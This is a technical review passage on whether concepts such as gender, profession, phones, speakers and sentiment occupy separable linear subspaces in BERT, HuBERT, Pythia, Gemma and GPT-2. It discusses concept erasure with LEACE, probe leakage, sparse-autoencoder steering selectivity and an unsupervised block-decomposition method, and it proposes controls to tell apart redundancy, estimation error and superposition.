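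Gender can be predicted with 95.4% accuracy from a random subspace of the same size as the profession subspace. It can be predicted far less accurately from LEACE's profession subspace, which is evidence that profession and gender are separate there. But gender can be predicted from the covariance method's profession subspace as accurately as from the full activations.

Removing LEACE's profession subspace also lowers accuracy on gender from 99.1% to 84.9%. Overlapping directions could cause this, but so could correlated labels. If features add linearly, the average activation for a profession is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's average value in that profession. When some professions have a larger share of women than others, their averages differ along the gender direction. The estimated profession subspace then includes part of that direction, even if the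 true gender and profession directions are orthogonal. Re-estimating the subspace from equal numbers of men and women in each profession would remove this effect but not any real overlap.

### Redundancy and the leaking classifier

Removing the gender subspace found by logistic regression or LDA barely affects how well a new classifier predicts gender from the remaining activations. Naowarat and colleagues attribute such leakage to redundant copies of the concept in the activations.

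Removing the direction a probe finds can leave part of a concept behind, even in a network with one feature and two neurons. Suppose both neurons equal gender, coded as +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a variance of 1 in the first neuron and 4 in the second. Gender shifts both neurons equally, so its representation direction is (1, 1). The best probe gives more weight to the less noisy neuron, so it points along (4, 1), and its accuracy is 87%. After the probe direction is removed, a new classifier can still predict gender with 64% accuracy. Removing (1, 1) instead reduces accuracy to chance, 50%.

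This example has fewer features than dimensions, so it doesn't involve superposition. Overlap with a strong nuisance feature would also tilt the best probe away from the representation direction. In general, the probe and representation directions coincide only if the matrix N in the earlier formula b = N⁻¹a_c stretches a_c without turning it. Leakage from a classifier's subspace shows that this condition fails, but it doesn't show whether superposition is the cause.

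The average difference between two classes is a single vector, no matter how many neurons carry copies of the concept. Deleting that vector, as LEACE does, removes every linear copy at once, which is consistent with LEACE's low leakage for gender. Redundancy can therefore explain the leakage of the classifier's subspace, but not any leakage that remains after LEACE.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

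Naowarat and colleagues took activations from the eleventh layer of HuBERT, a model that learns from recorded speech. The activations were for short slices of audio, each labelled with its speaker and one of 39 phones (speech sounds). They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people. They then trained and tested the classifiers on the same phones spoken by 40 different people, with 240 minutes of speech for training and 100 for testing.

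| Subspace | Estimator | Concept, inside | Concept, after removal | Other concept, inside | Other concept, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 6.9 | 77.4 |
| | LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 5.4 | 78.0 |
| | Centroid | 76.6 | 29.6 | 5.4 | 78.9 |
| | Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 5.7 | 78.8 |
| | Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
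| Speakers | Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 26.2 | 87.6 |
| | LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 11.7 | 87.6 |
| | Centroid | 18.1 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| | Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 87.5 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 11.7 | 87.5 |
| | Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 57.7 | 87.6 |

At first sight, phones and speakers are almost completely separate. Phones can be predicted from the full activations with 87.8% accuracy and speakers with 79.9%, compared with 7.8% and 2.7% by guessing. Accuracy is only 5.7% when predicting speakers from LEACE's phone subspace, and 11.7% when predicting phones from its speaker subspace. Removing either subspace barely affects accuracy for the other concept.

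Only one of the four figures is much better than a random subspace would give. Speakers can be identified from a random subspace with only 7.5% accuracy, and removing one does no noticeable harm to phone identification. But phones affect HuBERT's activations so strongly that they can be identified with 57.7% accuracy from a random subspace the size of the speaker subspace, compared with 11.7% from LEACE's speaker subspace. This is the study's strongest evidence of separation, because a subspace is unlikely to contain so little information about phones by chance.

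Earlier studies of speech models used the centroid method and found that phone and speaker subspaces were approximately orthogonal. But phones can still be identified from the centroid method's speaker subspace with 61.3% accuracy, slightly higher than from a random subspace. Even a small overlap can carry information about a concept that varies as strongly as phones do. LDA and LEACE avoid this by adjusting their probe directions so that variation from phones cancels out. For these speakers, the two concepts are therefore closer to having independent subspaces than orthogonal ones.

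### Leakage on new data

On new data, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover, classifiers still identified phones with 29.6% accuracy and speakers with 54.4%, far above guessing. The same problem appeared in versions of BERT that other researchers had trained further to predict professions, where classifiers identified gender with 68.5% accuracy and profession with 38.0% after LEACE.

Sampling error alone causes some leakage. Suppose that two classes are equally common, with normal noise of equal size in every direction, and that LEACE estimates the difference between their averages from n independent texts. For a clearly readable concept, deletion leaves behind the error in that estimate, which has a length of about 2√(d/n) standard deviations of the noise. The best classifier on the remainder then has an accuracy of

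Φ(√(d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With HuBERT's 768 dimensions, this is 81% for 1,000 texts, 61% for 10,000 and 53% for 100,000. Neither redundancy nor superposition enters the calculation.

For speakers, the larger problem is that the subspace was estimated from different people than those it was tested on. The averages of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, and other people's voices may differ along other directions. To test this, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the same 40 people whose recordings trained the classifiers. Leakage on new recordings of those people fell to 2.7%, the level of guessing. The network and the size of the subspace had not changed, so the 54.4% leakage came from poor transfer between speakers.

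No such comparison exists for phones. If each phone shifted the activations the same way for every speaker, a subspace estimated from five hours of speech should transfer well. The 29.6% may mean that phone directions vary between speakers, or that 40 speakers are too few to estimate them. Adding speakers would help distinguish these explanations, since leakage should fall towards the level of guessing only if there were too few speakers.

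Naowarat and colleagues also estimated speaker subspaces of different sizes from 1,172 people. The last column of the next table gives r/d, the average share of any direction's squared length that a random subspace of each size would contain.

| Dimensions | Speakers, inside | Speakers, after removal | Phones, inside | Phones, after removal | Share expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 11.0 | 87.6 | 5% |
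| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 87.4 | 13% |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 26.5 | 86.8 | 26% |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 86.0 | 39% |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 55.1 | 84.8 | 52% |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 65% |
| 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 78% |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 63.4 | 91% |

A subspace needs hundreds of dimensions to capture nearly all the information about unfamiliar speakers, and a subspace that large also reveals phones. With 700 dimensions, it reveals them almost as well as the full activations do. This trade-off would occur even without superposition, because a large subspace contains a large share of almost every direction. The speaker subspace needs more than 400 dimensions to reveal phones as well as a random 40-dimensional subspace does.

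A larger subspace need not be less pure, however, because the averages of 39 phones differ along at most 38 directions, which leaves 730 dimensions for everything else. Some of the weaker speaker directions must therefore also carry phone information. They may be estimation errors caused by which phones each person happened to say, or they may reflect differences in how people pronounce particular phones. Having everyone read the same text would reduce the estimation errors but preserve the pronunciation differences.

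When only 40 speakers are used to estimate the speaker subspace, no layer of HuBERT has one that both captures most of the speaker information and transfers to new people. Early layers have more speaker information inside the estimated subspace than later layers do, but also more outside it.

### Four concepts with controlled correlations

Biographies and recordings vary in many ways that nobody has labelled. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this variation by generating sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

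When labels were uncorrelated, linear probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had near-perfect accuracy on their own concepts and performed at chance on the others. This result supports separation, but the setting made separation easier, because exact probes can exist despite superposition when so few features vary across the sentences.

Mueller and colleagues then oversampled positive sentences about science in the training data, so that sentiment and topic were correlated there but not in the test data. They scored each probe by how strongly its output correlated with the true label. Scores held steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then fell. In a second experiment, with past tense and passive voice, probes scored well until a sharp drop at 0.9. The network's directions were the same at every level of correlation, so the decline came from the probes' training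 data. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of activation vectors, kept its score steady even at a correlation of 1, but that score was lower than an ordinary probe's on less correlated data.

Sparse autoencoders also seemed to separate the concepts. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over several latents. Classifiers usually improved little when given more than about ten latents.

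Mueller and colleagues got a different result when they used these latents to steer the models. For each concept value, such as "science", they set the best-correlated latent to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity score divides the change in the target value by the sum of the absolute changes in all values of the other three concepts.

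Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models, and the highest score for any single latent was 1.29. A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. On average, each of the seven to nine values of the other concepts then changes by roughly half the intended effect. Choosing latents by their estimated influence on the final probes made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

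Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and found that the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. They conclude that the latents act on disjoint subspaces, yet still change several concepts. Their 2026 ACL conference abstract reports "a near absence of interaction effects", which is closer to what the experiment measured. If later layers respond linearly, the effects of any two vectors add up, even if the vectors point in the same direction. Additive effects therefore show that the later computation is close to linear, but do not establish the angle between the latents.

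Superposition could explain the side effects, since steering with a vector that overlaps the directions of other concepts would change those concepts too. But the latent's decoder direction may also be a poor estimate of the concept's representation direction, which the experiments with nearly random decoders showed can happen. Steering at five times the usual maximum may push activations into regions where probes trained on ordinary sentences are unreliable. Later layers may also link the concepts because they are related in ordinary text. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much the final probes respond to any large disturbance. Smaller steps along the average difference between matched sentences would test the quality of the directions.

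### Looking for blocks without labels

All these tests start from concepts that researchers chose. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for separate subspaces without labels. They started from groups of mutually exclusive features. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under" but not both. Toy models tend to store the features in such a group in the same subspace.

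Huang and Hahn first trained the ReLU toy model on 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature on 75% of inputs and none on the rest. The model represented the groups in orthogonal subspaces, with overlapping directions within each group. When each group was active on only 25% of inputs, so that the two were rarely active together, directions from different groups overlapped slightly. They also varied the width of a model with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features.

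| Dimensions | Variance the model failed to reconstruct | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6% | The two groups of 15 share dimensions |
| 12 | 6.6% | Each group has its own orthogonal subspace |
| 16 | 1.6% | Some directions within a group are orthogonal too |

Their search method, neighbour-distance minimisation, needs only activation vectors:

1. Rotate the activation space and cut the new coordinates into small blocks.
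2. Within each block, find every vector's nearest neighbour in a large sample.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance between neighbours.
4. Merge blocks that share a lot of information, and continue until no pair exceeds a set threshold.

If a block holds a single group of mutually exclusive features, the activations in it lie along a few lines, so each has a close neighbour. If the block mixes two groups, the activations spread over planes and their neighbours are further apart. The method recovered the groups almost perfectly in the smaller toy models. In models with 160 and 400 features it came close, but the search sometimes got stuck.

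Huang and Hahn tested whether known pieces of information each lay in a single block in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 dimensions. After a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives more probability to endings above 32. They replaced one block's content with what it held when the sentence said 1701 instead of 1732, and measured how far the total probability of valid endings fell. One block of 64 dimensions lowered it by 29.7 percentage points. The next most influential block was twice as large but lowered it by only 5.4 points, and none of the other eleven changed it by more than 1.9.

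Huang and Hahn summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block has nearly all the effect. The average, which includes versions of the coefficient that adjust for a block's size and variance, was 0.71 for their blocks, 0.21 for random blocks and 0.56 for blocks built from groups of autoencoder latents. The 0.71 is from the best of 24 settings, which they selected using these same tests, and the worst setting scored 0.52. Some information was less concentrated, such as a person's name, which had an unadjusted score of only 0.50.

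Many blocks also had a recognisable meaning. In one layer, separate blocks carried the current token, the previous one, its position and the topic of the text. Some small blocks had no clear interpretation.

Huang and Hahn then tested a conflict between what a text states and what a model has learned. In the text, Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to name his field. Before any change, Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the text about 60% of the time. Replacing one block of 256 dimensions with its content from a text about an invented person made the model follow the text every time. When the researchers replaced only the first mention of Planck with an invented name, which mainly disrupts copying from the text, the same block had no effect. A block of 64 dimensions showed the reverse pattern. Gemma-2-2B also had blocks that mainly affected one of the two sources of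 knowledge, but the detailed mechanisms in these models are unknown.

These results are compatible with superposition, since features can overlap within a block even when the blocks are separate. They also provide little evidence about whether a single concept has its own subspace. The blocks are orthogonal because the method requires it, and each starts with 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect a variable with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy a much smaller space.

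Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced the RAVEL benchmark in 2024 to test whether a method can separate attributes of the same entity, such as a city's country and continent. According to Mueller and colleagues, results on RAVEL and later benchmarks suggest that sparse autoencoders generally perform worse than simple methods trained with labels. Naowarat and colleagues compare the trade-off in their large speaker subspaces with one that RAVEL's developers found in language models.

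Poor separation on RAVEL need not come from superposition either. A city's country determines its continent, so a subspace that fully identifies the country also reveals the continent, regardless of the angle between their directions. Huang and Hahn used RAVEL only for the names in their test with Nobel laureates, and did not look for a separate subspace for each attribute. They doubted that a network would store such closely related attributes separately, and their own method might merge them. A fairer test of superposition would use attributes whose values can occur in every combination.

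### Controls that would tell the causes apart

Under the additive model, the rival explanations predict different responses to the four changes in the next table. In the first row, the researcher removes a probe direction but leaves other copies of the concept in place.

| Cause of poor separation | Estimate the subspace on the test population | Make the labels independent | Activate more nuisances | Widen the network, same stored features |
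|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Remains | Remains | No consistent change | Remains |
| Related meanings | Remains | Shrinks, if the values can vary independently | Little change | Remains |
| Badly estimated subspace | Shrinks | Little change | Can grow, because estimates become noisier | Can grow, because there is more to estimate |
| Interference | Remains | Remains | Grows | Shrinks |

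With random directions, the variance of the interference is about k/d, where k is the number of active nuisances and d is the width. It should therefore double when k doubles and halve when d doubles. The effect of width is harder to test in trained networks because a wider network may use the extra dimensions to store more features. Steering was not consistently more selective in Gemma-2-2B than in the much narrower Pythia-70M, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because Gemma may store more features and the two models also differ in depth and training data.

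Huang and Hahn varied width only in toy models, and none of the three studies varied the number of active nuisances in a trained language or speech model. Mueller and colleagues' grammar would make it fairly easy to vary that number. A researcher could add attributes such as formality, certainty or place to the sentences one at a time, keep all labels independent, and re-estimate each subspace from a large sample. If interference limits the separation, sentiment should become harder to read linearly as more attributes vary, and the effect should be weaker in wider models trained on the same text.
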